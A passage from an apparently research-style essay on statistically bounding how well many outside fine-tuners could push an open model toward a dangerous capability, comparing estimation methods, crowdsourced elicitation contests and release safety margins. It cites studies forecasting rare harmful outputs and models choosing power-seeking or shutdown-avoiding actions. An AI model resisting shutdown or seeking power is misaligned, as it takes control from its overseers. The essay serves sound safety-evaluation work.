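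To show that the chance across 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the evaluator must lower the bound on $p$ to about 0.005%, which takes about 58,000 clean runs. That is roughly 58 clean runs per attempt, so the four attempts in the earlier middle estimate for people who mean harm would require about 234. If AI agents did those 234 runs for $200 to $240 each in chip time, the earlier estimate for a model like gpt-oss-120b, the total would be about $50,000. A developer could afford that, but the agents would have to be as good at fine-tuning as the people they represent.

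The method needs so many runs because it uses only whether each run passed, not how far it fell short. Twenty runs that all scored below 30 give the same bound as twenty that scored 59. The advantage is that the method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It does assume that the runs are independent and come from the same distribution as the outside attempts, and if that is false, an evaluator can't tell from a record with no passes. For example, an evaluator could retrain on the same poor data 58,000 times and never see a pass, and the first actor with better data might still succeed.

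### Fitting a normal curve

Fitting a normal curve uses the distances between results. The evaluator calculates the average and standard deviation of its runs and puts them into the formulas for the maximum. The method's weakness is that a small sample gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

If the scores are normal, the quantity $(N-1)s^2/\sigma^2$ follows a chi-square distribution with $N-1$ degrees of freedom, where $s$ is the measured standard deviation and $\sigma$ the true one. This gives a 95% interval for $\sigma$:

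$$s\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}}\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\; s\sqrt{\frac{N-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}.$$

With ten runs and normally distributed scores, the 95% confidence interval for the standard deviation extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the measured value. As an example, we can assume that the evaluator measures a standard deviation of 4 points and that the average of 46 is known.

| Runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation | Expected best of 1,000 attempts | Chance that any of them passes 60 |
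|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 to 7.3 | 54.9 to 69.7 | 0.02% to nearly 100% |
| 30 | 3.2 to 5.4 | 56.3 to 63.4 | 0.6% to 99% |
| 100 | 3.5 to 4.6 | 57.4 to 61.1 | 3% to 73% |

Even with 100 runs, the evaluator cannot say whether a pass is unlikely or probable. Using only the measured value of 4 gives the 21% chance calculated earlier. Averaging over every combination of mean and standard deviation that fits ten runs, weighted by how well each fits, gives more than 40%.

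The scores may also not be normally distributed. The evaluator can check this with a normal probability plot, which graphs the sorted scores against the values expected from a normal distribution. If they match, the points form a straight line. The plot will clearly show whether the scores form two groups, but with ten runs it can't show much else, and it never shows what happens above the highest score.

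#### Scores near 0 or 100%

Test scores have upper and lower limits, but a normal curve has neither. If runs average 92% with a standard deviation of 4 points, a normal curve puts the expected best of 1,000 runs at 105%. When scores are near zero, the estimate can instead be too low.

Suppose runs on a hard test centre on 4%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A normal curve on the ordinary scale puts the expected best of 1,000 runs at about 14%. The evaluator can instead convert each score $p$ to its log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit. An increase of one unit takes a score from 50% to 73%, or from 1% to 2.7%. A standard deviation of 3 points around 4% is about 0.78 units, and a normal curve on this scale puts the expected best of 1,000 at about 34%.

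I trust the log-odds more, because going from 4% to 8% on a hard test usually takes a bigger improvement than going from 50% to 54%. But ten runs are too few to show which scale is right, and the two estimates here differ by 20 points. If the conclusion depends on the scale, the evaluator should report both estimates.

A score of exactly zero has no log-odds. If every run scores zero, the sample also has no spread, so the evaluator needs an easier test or a finer measure, such as the probability the model gives to each right answer.

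### Tuning curves

Machine learning researchers have a version of the same problem. They want to know whether one method beats another or merely had more tuning. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed reporting the expected best score for every number of runs up to the number actually made. The resulting graph is a tuning curve. If $y_{(1)},\dots,y_{(N)}$ are the scores in ascending order, without ties, their estimate is

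$$\hat E[\text{best of }n]=\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that $y_{(i)}$ would be the best of $n$ scores drawn from the sample with replacement. Dodge and colleagues compared a simple statistical method with a neural network on classifying the sentiment of sentences, running each 50 times. The simple method did better on average with a budget of fewer than ten runs, and the neural network did better with more.

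This formula cannot estimate a score above the highest one observed, because it takes a weighted average of the observed scores. The curve therefore always levels off at that highest score. A developer whose best of 20 runs scored 53 would get an estimate of 53 for the best of 1,000 attempts, and could mistake the flat curve for evidence that scores cannot go higher. Dodge and colleagues say they make no claim about extrapolating beyond the runs made.

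The estimate is also too low within the sample. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) attributes this to drawing with replacement, which can pick the same run twice and leave out the best one. With 20 runs, the formula for the best of 20 gives the highest score a weight of only 64%. The paper corrects the bias by averaging the best score over every group of $n$ different runs.

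They also tested confidence intervals made by resampling the runs. In simulations based on real text classifiers, with 50 runs in each sample, nominal 95% intervals for the best of 20 contained the true value only about 70% of the time. Resampling works poorly here because it cannot produce a score higher than the best one in the sample.

#### Bands without an assumed shape

Lourie and colleagues show by example that a tuning curve can mislead without a good interval. They drew two samples of 25 runs for the same pair of text classifiers. The first classifier overtook the second after enough tuning in one sample but never did in the other, and neither curve gave any sign of this disagreement.

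Lourie and colleagues constructed confidence bands that hold for any continuous score distribution. For any such distribution, the share of all possible runs that score below the $i$-th lowest of $N$ runs follows a Beta$(i,N+1-i)$ distribution. This puts limits on the share at each observed score. They widened the limits until all of them held together with the chosen confidence, raised them to the power $k$ to get limits for the best of $k$ runs, and read off the median. In simulations, the bands contained the true curve as often as they should.

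The upper band eventually becomes infinite because, without an assumption about the shape of the score distribution, a sample can't limit how far the next score might exceed the highest one so far. Lourie and colleagues found that bounding the first $k$ points of the curve at 80% confidence takes about $6.25k$ runs, or about 6,250 runs for 1,000 attempts.

An evaluator interested only in the best of 1,000 attempts needs somewhat fewer runs. The highest of $N$ runs falls below the median best of $k$ attempts with probability $0.5^{N/k}$, so for $k = 1{,}000$ the highest of about 4,300 runs is a 95% upper bound on that median. This is far fewer than the 58,000 runs needed when counting passes, but it gives a weaker guarantee, because the best outside attempt will exceed its median half the time.

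#### The noisy quadratic

To extrapolate from a smaller sample, Lourie and colleagues later used the way hyperparameter search works to derive the shape of the score distribution near the best score. Their experiments on seeds and hyperparameters showed that average scores form a smooth hill around the best settings, or a bowl if lower is better. A setting at distance $r$ from the top of the hill falls short of the best score by an amount proportional to $r^2$. If $\gamma$ hyperparameters matter, the settings within that distance fill a volume proportional to $r^\gamma$. The chance that a random setting comes within $\delta$ points of the best score is therefore proportional to $\delta^{\gamma/2}$.

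Without seed noise, the probability of scoring $y$ or less is then

$$F(y)=1-\left(\frac{\beta-y}{\beta-\alpha}\right)^{\gamma/2},\qquad \alpha\le y\le\beta.$$

The ceiling $\beta$ is the score of the best possible settings. The bottom of the fitted range, $\alpha$, determines how thinly scores are spread below the ceiling. Actual runs can score below $\alpha$ because the formula describes only the good runs. The exponent contains $\gamma$, the effective number of hyperparameters, which can be much smaller than the number people adjust. Lourie and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ at 2 for three image classifiers with seven adjustable hyperparameters and at 1 for two language models with five.

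The best of $n$ runs lies roughly at the score that one run in $n$ exceeds. Setting $1-F(y)=1/n$ gives its distance from the ceiling:

$$\beta-\text{best}\approx(\beta-\alpha)\,n^{-2/\gamma}.$$

| Effective number of hyperparameters | Share of the range still missing after 10 runs | After 100 runs | After 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 32% | 10% | 3% |
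| 8 | 56% | 32% | 18% |

With one or two effective hyperparameters, 100,000 more runs could add little to the best result a developer has found in 100. This is some of the best evidence that one careful attempt can exhaust a given approach.

Whether scores have a ceiling matters as much as how fast they approach it. Suppose $\gamma=2$, with scores ranging from 36 to a ceiling of 56. The average is 46 and the standard deviation is 5.8. The best of 1,000 attempts is just under 56, and none can pass 60. Under a normal curve with the same average and standard deviation, the expected best is 64.7 and the chance that at least one attempt passes 60 is above 99.9%. An evaluator with ten scores often couldn't tell which of the two distributions they came from.

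Adding seed noise gives the noisy quadratic distribution, which has no hard limit because a lucky seed can lift a run above the ceiling. With the noise measured for the image classifier, the luckiest of 1,000 seeds would add only about 0.4 points. In training where seeds change the score by tens of points, $\beta$ would be a poor guide to the best result.

Lourie and colleagues tested extrapolation by estimating the curve from 48 of their 1,024 runs in each of three settings and comparing it with the curve from all 1,024. The shape-free bands became uninformative after 8 runs. The fitted bands stayed informative past 48 and contained the true curve whenever the shape-free ones did. But three settings are a small test, because at the 80% confidence level they used, even perfectly calibrated bands would miss the true curve in at least one of the three about half the time.

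The evaluator must also look at the scores and choose the cutoff above which the formula applies. If a slightly different cutoff moves the fitted ceiling by several points, the data do not really determine the ceiling. The settings must come from random search. Engineers who look at each result before choosing the next settings will usually find good ones sooner, but their scores no longer come from one fixed distribution, so the formula does not describe them.

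### Extrapolating from the highest scores

With extreme value theory, a statistician can estimate high scores without knowing why they occur. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three families of distributions, whatever the rest of the scores look like. The statistician can therefore fit a curve to the highest scores and ignore the rest. Hydrologists have long used such methods to estimate the risk of floods larger than any on record.

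In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied the theory to queries sent to one model. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions. The researchers wanted to use a small sample that had produced no harmful responses to predict how dangerous the worst of many more queries would be.

Their solution begins with a finer measure of risk. If a model refuses a request once, it may still comply on the ten-thousandth try. The elicitation probability of a query, $p$, is the chance that a sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. It varies from query to query even when every answer so far has been harmless. They convert it to a score,

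$$\psi=-\ln(-\ln p),$$

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above $\psi$ falls along a straight line, $\ln S(\psi)=a\psi+b$. They fit $a$ and $b$ to the ten highest scores. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is then

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\ln n+b}{a}.$$

Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest 0.1% have probabilities above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, when queries become ten times rarer. If the straight-line trend continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold step, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The riskiest query in 100,000 would therefore have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%.

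#### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main test, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and had a language model write 100,000 queries about each. For each query, they measured how likely four Claude models were to answer with a particular sentence containing harmful information. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast the highest value of that probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

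They compared their method with a normal curve fitted to all the scores $\psi$. Errors are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Average error, line through the ten highest scores | Average error, normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of the harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| How often a query makes a harmful keyword likely | 0.8 | 3.7 |
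| Chance that at least one answer contains the sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest probability of choosing a misaligned action | 0.06 | 0.12 |

The last row comes from multiple-choice questions about topics such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The researchers asked these questions under many different system prompts (the instructions a developer gives a model for a particular use).

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, which is large for a safety decision. The forecasts for the harmful sentence were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, while forecasts from the normal curve were too low in 72%. Ordinary queries mostly determine the normal curve's spread, and they were a poor guide to the most dangerous queries. This is a reason not to use the normal curve for fine-tuning attempts either.

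Jones and colleagues also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from a better one. They chose correctly 63% of the time, and 79% when the choice made a difference of more than two orders of magnitude. An evaluator with a fixed budget faces the same choice between many cheap fine-tuning runs and a few expensive ones.

The researchers acknowledge several limits. With only ten scores, chance differences between samples can move the line. The researchers did not estimate the uncertainty of each forecast. The test queries came from the same source as the later queries, and the simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers.

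Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the method on toxic messages that real users had sent to chatbots. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

The forecast error has three sources. Even if the tail is straight, the highest scores vary by chance, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. If the tail curves, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the later queries include a rare, dangerous kind that the sample lacks, the forecast is too low. In one experiment, specially optimised attacks made up only 0.32% of the queries, so a sample of 44 usually contained none, while a set of 891 usually contained at least one.

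A missing kind of query may explain why the two papers found errors in opposite directions. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a substance by giving one model the same instructions, so those queries probably had more in common than messages from real users do. Outside fine-tuners are probably more like the real users, because they choose their methods independently and some will try things that nobody else does.

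#### From queries to fine-tuning attempts

To use this method for fine-tuning, the evaluator has to replace each query with a complete attempt, which produces a different model. The first difficulty is sample size. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest scores from at least 100 queries. An evaluator with only ten fine-tuning runs would have to fit it to all of them, including the worst. Fitting it to only the highest scores would take about 100 attempts, which might cost $20,000 to $24,000 in chip time with AI agents, at the prices given earlier.

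The evaluator also needs a score that can keep rising. Elicitation probabilities work on the scale $\psi$, and test scores can be converted to log-odds, but if every attempt scores zero, the method has nothing to extrapolate. The measurements must also be precise, because a few lucky scores at the top would change the slope of the fitted line. Jones and colleagues could calculate probabilities directly from the model in most of their experiments, whereas a score on a 150-question test includes several points of noise.

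Extrapolating from 100 attempts to 1,000 covers only a factor of ten, and Jones and colleagues tested factors of up to 900. It is harder to find 100 attempts that represent the 1,000 outside attempts. Suppose 1% of outside actors have a much better kind of data. A random sample of 100 attempts has a 37% chance of including none from these actors, but 1,000 attempts would include about ten.

An evaluator can check the forecast on its own runs by fitting the line to some of them and predicting the best result among the rest. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* split queries in a similar way, using 30% for fitting and 70% for testing. An evaluator with 100 attempts would use 30 to predict the best of the other 70. A bad forecast would be a good reason to abandon the method, but an accurate one would support it only mildly, since both groups could lack the same kind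 of attempt.

An alternative to extrapolation is importance sampling, in which the evaluator deliberately oversamples the attempts most likely to succeed and then corrects for how rare they are. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses rare-event sampling to estimate individual probabilities, and warns that finding one failure is different from knowing how often it occurs. The correction requires the evaluator to know how common each kind of attempt is. If strong attempts are 1% of the total and the evaluator assumes 10%, it will overestimate the chance of success per attempt by about a factor of ten. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that estimates for queries similarly vary substantially with the assumed distribution of prompts. The distribution of fine-tuning attempts is much harder to specify.

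### Different data and methods

An estimated ceiling can mislead even when the fit is good, as it did for the image classifier ConvNext Tiny. Lourie and colleagues tried 512 random combinations of its hyperparameters, using a range of settings they had chosen for another model. The noisy quadratic fitted the scores very well, and the best accuracy was 74.9%. ConvNext's creators had already reached 82.1%, but the range that Lourie and colleagues searched didn't allow enough training for the model to match that. More runs inside that range would have made the estimate of its ceiling more precise, but wouldn't have shown that accuracy could be about seven points higher.

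A ceiling estimated from one approach's runs applies only to that combination of model, data, training method and range of settings, so it may not hold for other people's attempts. A normal curve or a line through the highest scores has no explicit ceiling, but it too describes only the kinds of attempt in the sample. Scores from an actor with a collection of expert laboratory notes, or a new way to train on long tasks, come from a different distribution.

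The evaluator can reduce the problem by fitting a separate ceiling to each of several approaches. The spread between those ceilings is a better guide to outside attempts than the spread within any one approach, because a competent actor will tune its own method until it is close to that method's ceiling. But with only ten approaches, and assuming their ceilings are normally distributed, the interval for the standard deviation of the ceilings again extends from 0.69 to 1.83 times the estimate. More runs of the same ten approaches will not narrow it much, so the evaluator needs more approaches, preferably from someone who did not choose the first ten.

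## Having outside teams make the attempts before release

A developer can pay several outside teams to fine-tune the model before release, each working on its own. The evaluator then observes how much the teams' results differ instead of estimating it from one team's runs. If 20 such teams are as good as the actors who will try later, the symmetry argument also applies to them. The best of the 20 would then have an 83% chance (20/24) of beating the best of four later attempts, and a 54% chance (20/37) of beating the best of 17.

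No developer appears to have published a test like this for a dangerous ability. The closest evidence comes from contests.

### Palisade's hacking contests

Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, argue that evaluators should let outside teams compete to get the best performance from AI systems. They work at Palisade Research, which studies the dangerous abilities of AI. Their main reason is that single teams have sometimes greatly underestimated what models can do. Meta, for example, reported that models succeeded at 5% of its tests on buffer overflows, a kind of memory error that hackers exploit. Google's Project Zero raised this to 100% by changing the software around the model.

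In March 2025, Palisade and the training company Hack The Box held a 48-hour contest called AI vs. Humans, with 20 capture-the-flag challenges and $7,500 in prizes. Palisade set the difficulty so that its own agent, React&Plan, would solve about half of them, based on the agent's results on older challenges. A week later, some of the same agents entered Cyber Apocalypse, a harder and more varied contest with 62 challenges.

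| Agent | Who entered it | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Outside team | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Outside team | 19 | Did not enter |
| imperturbable | Outside team | 19 | Did not enter |
| Cyagent | Outside team | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Outside team | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
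| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

Four of the seven agents in AI vs. Humans solved 19 challenges. The table supports a weaker conclusion than that of Petrov and Volkov, who see this as a sign of the power of crowdsourcing. Palisade had expected its own agent, React&Plan, to solve about ten challenges, but it solved 14, so the challenges were easier than Palisade had intended. One of the four best agents was also Palisade's, a standard copy of Claude Code with instructions for this kind of contest. Palisade therefore reached 19 without another organisation's agent, though it needed a second approach to do so.

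The contest was also too easy to separate the best agents. CAI's makers had spent about 500 hours on their software and imperturbable's maker had spent 17, yet both agents solved 19 challenges. A harder test might have shown a large difference between them.

In Cyber Apocalypse, a contest that more than 8,000 human teams entered, CAI solved 20 challenges (32%) and came 859th. Palisade's best agent solved five (8%), so an evaluator relying on Palisade alone would have reported a quarter of the best result. The gap arose because about two thirds of the challenges required the agent to interact with another machine, and Palisade had not built its software for that. A careful evaluator who knew about this problem would have fixed it before drawing conclusions. All three of Palisade's agents shared this limitation, so their results are weak evidence of how much independent attempts vary.

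The contests also differ from fine-tuning in that teams built software around AI models of their own choice, rather than all fine-tuning the same model. Their results therefore reflect both differences between the models and differences in what each team did.

Recruiting was harder than Palisade had expected. It invited 14 teams to AI vs. Humans, and only two accepted. None of the nine invited start-ups took part, although Palisade had thought they would want the publicity. CAI, from another start-up, and imperturbable both joined without an invitation.

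### Contests to tune an open model

In 2026, NVIDIA ran a contest much closer to the case of many outside fine-tuners. NVIDIA's *Lessons From the Leaderboard* describes how 4,000 teams tried to improve the reasoning of one open model, Nemotron-3-Nano-30B. Each team submitted a small adapter for the model, all submissions ran on the same type of hardware, and a hidden leaderboard decided the final ranking. Aitherium's *Distilling Reasoning* (2026), a blog post by an entrant, puts the prizes at $50,000.

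These 4,000 attempts were far from independent, because participants shared their findings in more than 1,000 discussion posts. One participant, Tong Hui Kang, published a way to write out the reasoning for certain puzzles compactly enough to fit the length limit, and the top three teams all extended his idea. The contest is therefore better evidence of what fine-tuners can achieve by building on one another's work than of how much separate teams differ.

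NVIDIA does not report how far the winner beat the original model or how widely the final scores varied. But Kaggle, which hosted the contest, publishes leaderboards, so an evaluator could remove entries that copied a shared solution and calculate the spread of the remaining scores. That spread might be the best available measure of how much teams' results differ when they all start from the same model.

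The AI Mathematical Olympiad prizes, also on Kaggle, let each team choose its model. The first, in 2024, attracted 1,161 teams, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*, and the winner received $131,072 for solving 29 of 50 problems. A team from NVIDIA won the second with 34 of 50. In a snapshot of the second contest from CLIST's *Standings AI Mathematical Olympiad* (2025), 2nd place had 32 points, 1,799th had 13, and 2,050th had zero. With scores this spread out, many teams probably made little effort, so we could learn little about serious attempts from the standard deviation of all the scores.

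NVIDIA's team then published everything another team would need to build on its work: its code, fine-tuned models and training data (*AIMO-2 Winning Solution*, 2025). Other leading teams prefer to keep their methods private. MindsAI had the highest score, 55.5%, in the abstract reasoning contest described in *ARC Prize 2024* (2024), but it was ineligible for a prize because it chose not to publish its solution. A developer that wants the best teams to take part in a safety test should let them reveal their methods only to the evaluator.

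The NeurIPS LLM Efficiency Challenge of 2023 shows that a high score on one test may be a poor predictor of the score on the next. Saroufim, Perlitz and colleagues (2025) report in *NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Fine-tuning Competition* that 182 teams registered. Each team could pick a model from an approved list and fine-tune it for up to 24 hours on a single chip. The organisers scored the entries on published tasks, then tested the leading teams on hidden ones. They also ran the finalists' training code to check that the results were genuine.

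The finalists' scores on the published and hidden tasks were barely correlated (-0.08 in one of the contest's two tracks and 0.18 in the other). *The nextAI Solution to the NeurIPS 2023 LLM Efficiency Challenge* (2026) reports that one team came 7th of 33 on the published tasks and 11th of 17 on the hidden ones. Saroufim and colleagues suggest that teams had tuned their models too closely to the published tasks, or that the two sets measured different skills. The correlations were probably also weaker because only teams that had done well on the published tasks took the hidden test.

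The winning teams used standard software and concentrated on choosing data, which supports the view that data is an important source of variation. But the organisers scored each model by how often it beat the others, which can rank the entries without showing how far apart they are. Saroufim and colleagues also do not compare the winners with the baseline solutions they had given entrants.

### The winner's curse

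Even if no team tunes its model to the test, the highest score tends to overstate the true ability of the model that got it, because the team with that score has usually been lucky. This tendency is called the winner's curse.

Suppose 100 teams enter a contest. Their models' true abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a test of 150 questions adds noise with a standard deviation of 4.1. The standard deviation of the measured scores is then

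$$\sqrt{3^2+4.1^2}\approx 5.1.$$

The highest of 100 scores is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, which is $2.51\times5.1\approx12.7$ points. Real differences in ability account for only $3^2/(3^2+4.1^2)\approx0.35$ of the variance in scores, so the top scorer's true ability is on average only $0.35\times12.7\approx4.4$ points above the mean. The model with the highest true ability is on average $2.51\times3\approx7.5$ points above the mean, and it usually isn't the one with the top score.

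An evaluator who takes the top score as the best result will therefore overestimate it by about 5 points. Retesting only the top scorer will underestimate it by about 3 points, because a better model probably scored lower by chance.

*Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) gives an example from the third AI Mathematical Olympiad. Nitarach entered with gpt-oss-120b without fine-tuning it and submitted the same system 21 times. It solved 39.3 of the 50 problems on average, with a standard deviation of 1.7 and a best result of 42. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of 21 would average 42.5, so luck alone can explain the 42. Nitarach also tried telling the model to start by writing code. That version scored 41 on its first try, which looked like an improvement, but it scored 38 and 34 when Nitarach repeated it.

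None of the more than 20 variations that Nitarach tried on this model reliably improved the result. The top entry on the leaderboard scored 46, though it may have used a different model and may also have been lucky. A developer who had seen only Nitarach's results might conclude that it had reached the limit.

Testing the leading models again on fresh questions corrects for the winner's curse. The questions have to be new, because a model that was lucky with the old ones would be lucky with them again. Giving every model in the example a longer test would also help, because the top score would be closer to that model's true score, and the top scorer would be closer in ability to the best model.

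| Questions per model | Test noise | Average top score, in points above the mean | True ability of the top scorer | True ability of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 4.1 | 12.7 | 4.4 | 7.5 |
| 600 | 2.1 | 9.1 | 6.2 | 7.5 |
| 2,400 | 1.0 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 7.5 |

Giving 100 models 2,400 questions each is expensive, especially if each question is a hacking exercise that takes hours. Retesting only the leaders costs less, but too short a list can leave out the best model. After the 150-question test, the best model is among the top ten only about 60% of the time and among the top thirty about 87%.

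The evaluator can estimate the best result of later attempts by removing test noise from the measured spread and using the formula for the expected maximum, without knowing which model is best. It can then check the calculation against the retest results of the leading models.

### Whether more teams give a better result

Adding teams raises the chance that one of them finds an unusually good approach. But it makes each team less likely to win, so each may not try as hard. Terwiesch and Xu combined these two effects in a theoretical model in 2008 and concluded that a contest should often admit more entrants than economists had recommended.

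*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) looked for both effects in 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete. They had 75 minutes to solve a set of problems and competed for prizes in groups of up to 20. Groups of different sizes worked on the same problems, so the researchers could see what happened when a group had more members.

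Scores generally fell as groups grew, but the best score fell less than the rest. Extra competitors made the best score worse on problems with an established type of solution, where the loss of effort mattered more. They improved it on problems that combined several fields and where nobody could be sure which approach would work.

The strongest competitors may not lose motivation when they face more rivals. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* corrects mistakes in Terwiesch and Xu's theory and shows that some experts will work harder when more people enter, because they need a better result to win. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti's *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments* found this pattern in 755 contests to which TopCoder had randomly assigned people. Most contestants did worse with more rivals, but the most skilled did better. Innovation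 Growth Lab's summary of the study adds that the least skilled hardly reacted. This is encouraging for an evaluator because the best result depends mostly on the strongest teams.

Fine-tuning a model for a dangerous ability seems more like the uncertain problems, since it requires knowledge of both the subject and the training methods, and nobody knows in advance which data will work best. More teams should therefore help, although results from a 75-minute programming problem are weak evidence about months of fine-tuning.

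The loss of effort also comes from competing for a prize, which most outside actors won't be doing after release. Someone who wants to build a weapon won't try less hard because a thousand other people have downloaded the same model. A winner-take-all contest could therefore underestimate what outside actors will achieve. It would be better to pay every team for its time and add a bonus based on its score, not its rank.

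### A design for a multi-team test

Twenty teams would be a reasonable number for a first test. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from 0.76 to 1.46 times the measured value, compared with 0.69 to 1.83 for ten teams. Using 40 teams would narrow the interval only to between 0.82 and 1.28.

If each team worked for 500 hours, as CAI's makers did, and the developer paid an assumed $100 an hour, the labor would cost $1 million. Forty training runs per team, at the earlier estimate of $200 to $240 each, would add $160,000 to $192,000. The total is comparable to the seven-figure computing budget of the adversary that OpenAI imagined, and small compared with the cost of developing a leading model.

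The teams should not see one another's data, methods or scores, or the developer's. The evaluator should record what each team used, so that it can account for any recipes they have in common. Once the evaluator has measured how much the scores vary, the teams could read each other's reports, exchange models and spend a few more weeks building on the best ones. This second stage would show how much outside actors might gain from one another's work after release, as the leading Nemotron teams did from Kang's method.

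Most teams should choose their own data and methods, since outside actors will. But 20 teams could easily miss an approach that only one actor in a hundred would try, so the developer could pay a few more teams to try promising approaches that it has not tested. For gpt-oss, one such approach would have been further pre-training on the kind of biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. The evaluator should leave these extra teams out of the estimate of the spread, because they did not choose their own methods, but should count their results when looking for the best model.

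Security is the hardest practical problem. If a team leaks the weights, the model is public before the developer has decided whether to release it. Teams could work remotely on a secure cluster that does not let them copy the weights. They would need to run their own training code and be able to change any part of the model, because an interface with a few settings would prevent much of the variety the test is meant to measure. The evaluator should provide a working software environment and have every team try it early. In the Efficiency Challenge, more than half of the submitted software packages failed to build, and the organisers spent a lot of time repairing them.

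The developer also has to check who the participants are. Inviting only people it already knows would be simpler, but could exclude teams like CAI and imperturbable, which came to Palisade uninvited. A public call followed by background checks would keep the test open to such teams, though some good teams may refuse the checks.

The teams should train and test on harmless proxy tasks, such as breaking into practice systems or finding mistakes in laboratory work with harmless microbes. The tasks should range from ones that the original model can do to ones that no model has done, so that the best teams don't all finish near the maximum score. The evaluator needs separate sets of tasks for practice, the hidden ranking and retesting the leaders. Even a model trained only on harmless tasks may gain a dangerous skill, so the evaluator should decide beforehand who keeps the finished models and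 when to delete them.

The evaluator should set the stopping rule before the teams start. If a model clearly passes the capability threshold and does so again on fresh tasks, the test can stop immediately, because the inability argument has failed. The test should not stop early because of a run of low scores, since some approaches keep improving after others have stalled, as the system in *TrainExplorer* did on competition mathematics. For example, the teams could work for eight weeks, then get two more weeks each time the best retested score has risen over the previous two weeks by more than test noise would explain.

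## Setting a safety margin from the estimated maximum

Once an evaluator has estimated how many attempts outsiders will make and how much their results will differ, the developer can stop calling its own run an upper bound and make a claim that other people can check. In the invented example, where the developer scores 52 and the threshold is 60, the claim could read:

> In the two years after release, outside actors who can each spend up to $5 million on computing will make no more than 1,000 attempts to train this model for the tested ability. The chance that any attempt scores above 60% on our test is below 5%. We assume that the attempts are independent and their scores follow a bell curve with an average of 46% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

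A researcher who doubts this claim can dispute a specific part of it. For example, they could count 3,000 attempts in the first year, or score thirty derivatives and find that they average 50. By contrast, they could test the claim "our run is an upper bound" only by making a better model.

If one attempt passed 60, the inability argument for this model would fail, but the 5% estimate could still have been reasonable. A developer's record over many releases is better evidence of whether its estimates are reasonable. If the 5% estimate is correct for each of 20 models, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that attempts pass the threshold for four or more models is less than 2%.

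### Calculating the margin

To keep the chance of any pass below $q$, a single attempt's chance of passing must be below

$$1-(1-q)^{1/n}.$$

With 1,000 attempts and a $q$ of 5%, that is about one in 19,500. On a bell curve, a score this rare lies $z = 3.88$ standard deviations above the average, so the best outside result has a 95% probability of staying below $\mu+z\sigma$. In the example, this limit is 57.7 if the standard deviation between attempts is 3 points, and 65.4 if it is 5. The same developer score therefore supports release only if the standard deviation is 3.

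The developer can also work out how far below the threshold its own result has to be. If $T$ is the threshold and, as before, $D$ is the developer's score and $h$ its head start, the margin has to satisfy

$$T-D \ge \sigma(z-h).$$

The developer's actual margin is 8 points. With a six-point lead over the outside average, it needs a margin of 5.7 points if the standard deviation is 3 and 13.4 points if it is 5. It could therefore release the model with a score of up to 54.3 in the first case, but only 46.6 in the second.

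The next table gives the 95% limit for other numbers of attempts, with and without a correlation of 0.5 between their scores. The last column gives the largest standard deviation at which independent attempts would still support release.

| Attempts | Spread 3, independent | Spread 3, correlated | Spread 5, independent | Spread 5, correlated | Largest spread that supports release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
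| 17 | 54.2 | 53.8 | 59.7 | 59.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 55.9 | 55.1 | 62.4 | 61.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 57.7 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 63.7 | 3.6 |
| 10,000 | 59.2 | 57.8 | 68.1 | 65.7 | 3.2 |

With a spread of 3, the limit stays below 60 even with 10,000 attempts. With a spread of 5, it is just below 60 with 17 attempts and 60 or higher with 100. The correlation doesn't change the decision in any row.

A 5% chance may be far too high if passing the threshold could lead to mass deaths. For 1,000 independent attempts with a spread of 3, lowering $q$ from 5% to 1% raises the limit from 57.7 to 58.8. Lowering it to 0.1% raises the limit to 60.3, and the developer can no longer justify release.

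### Where the next dollar should go

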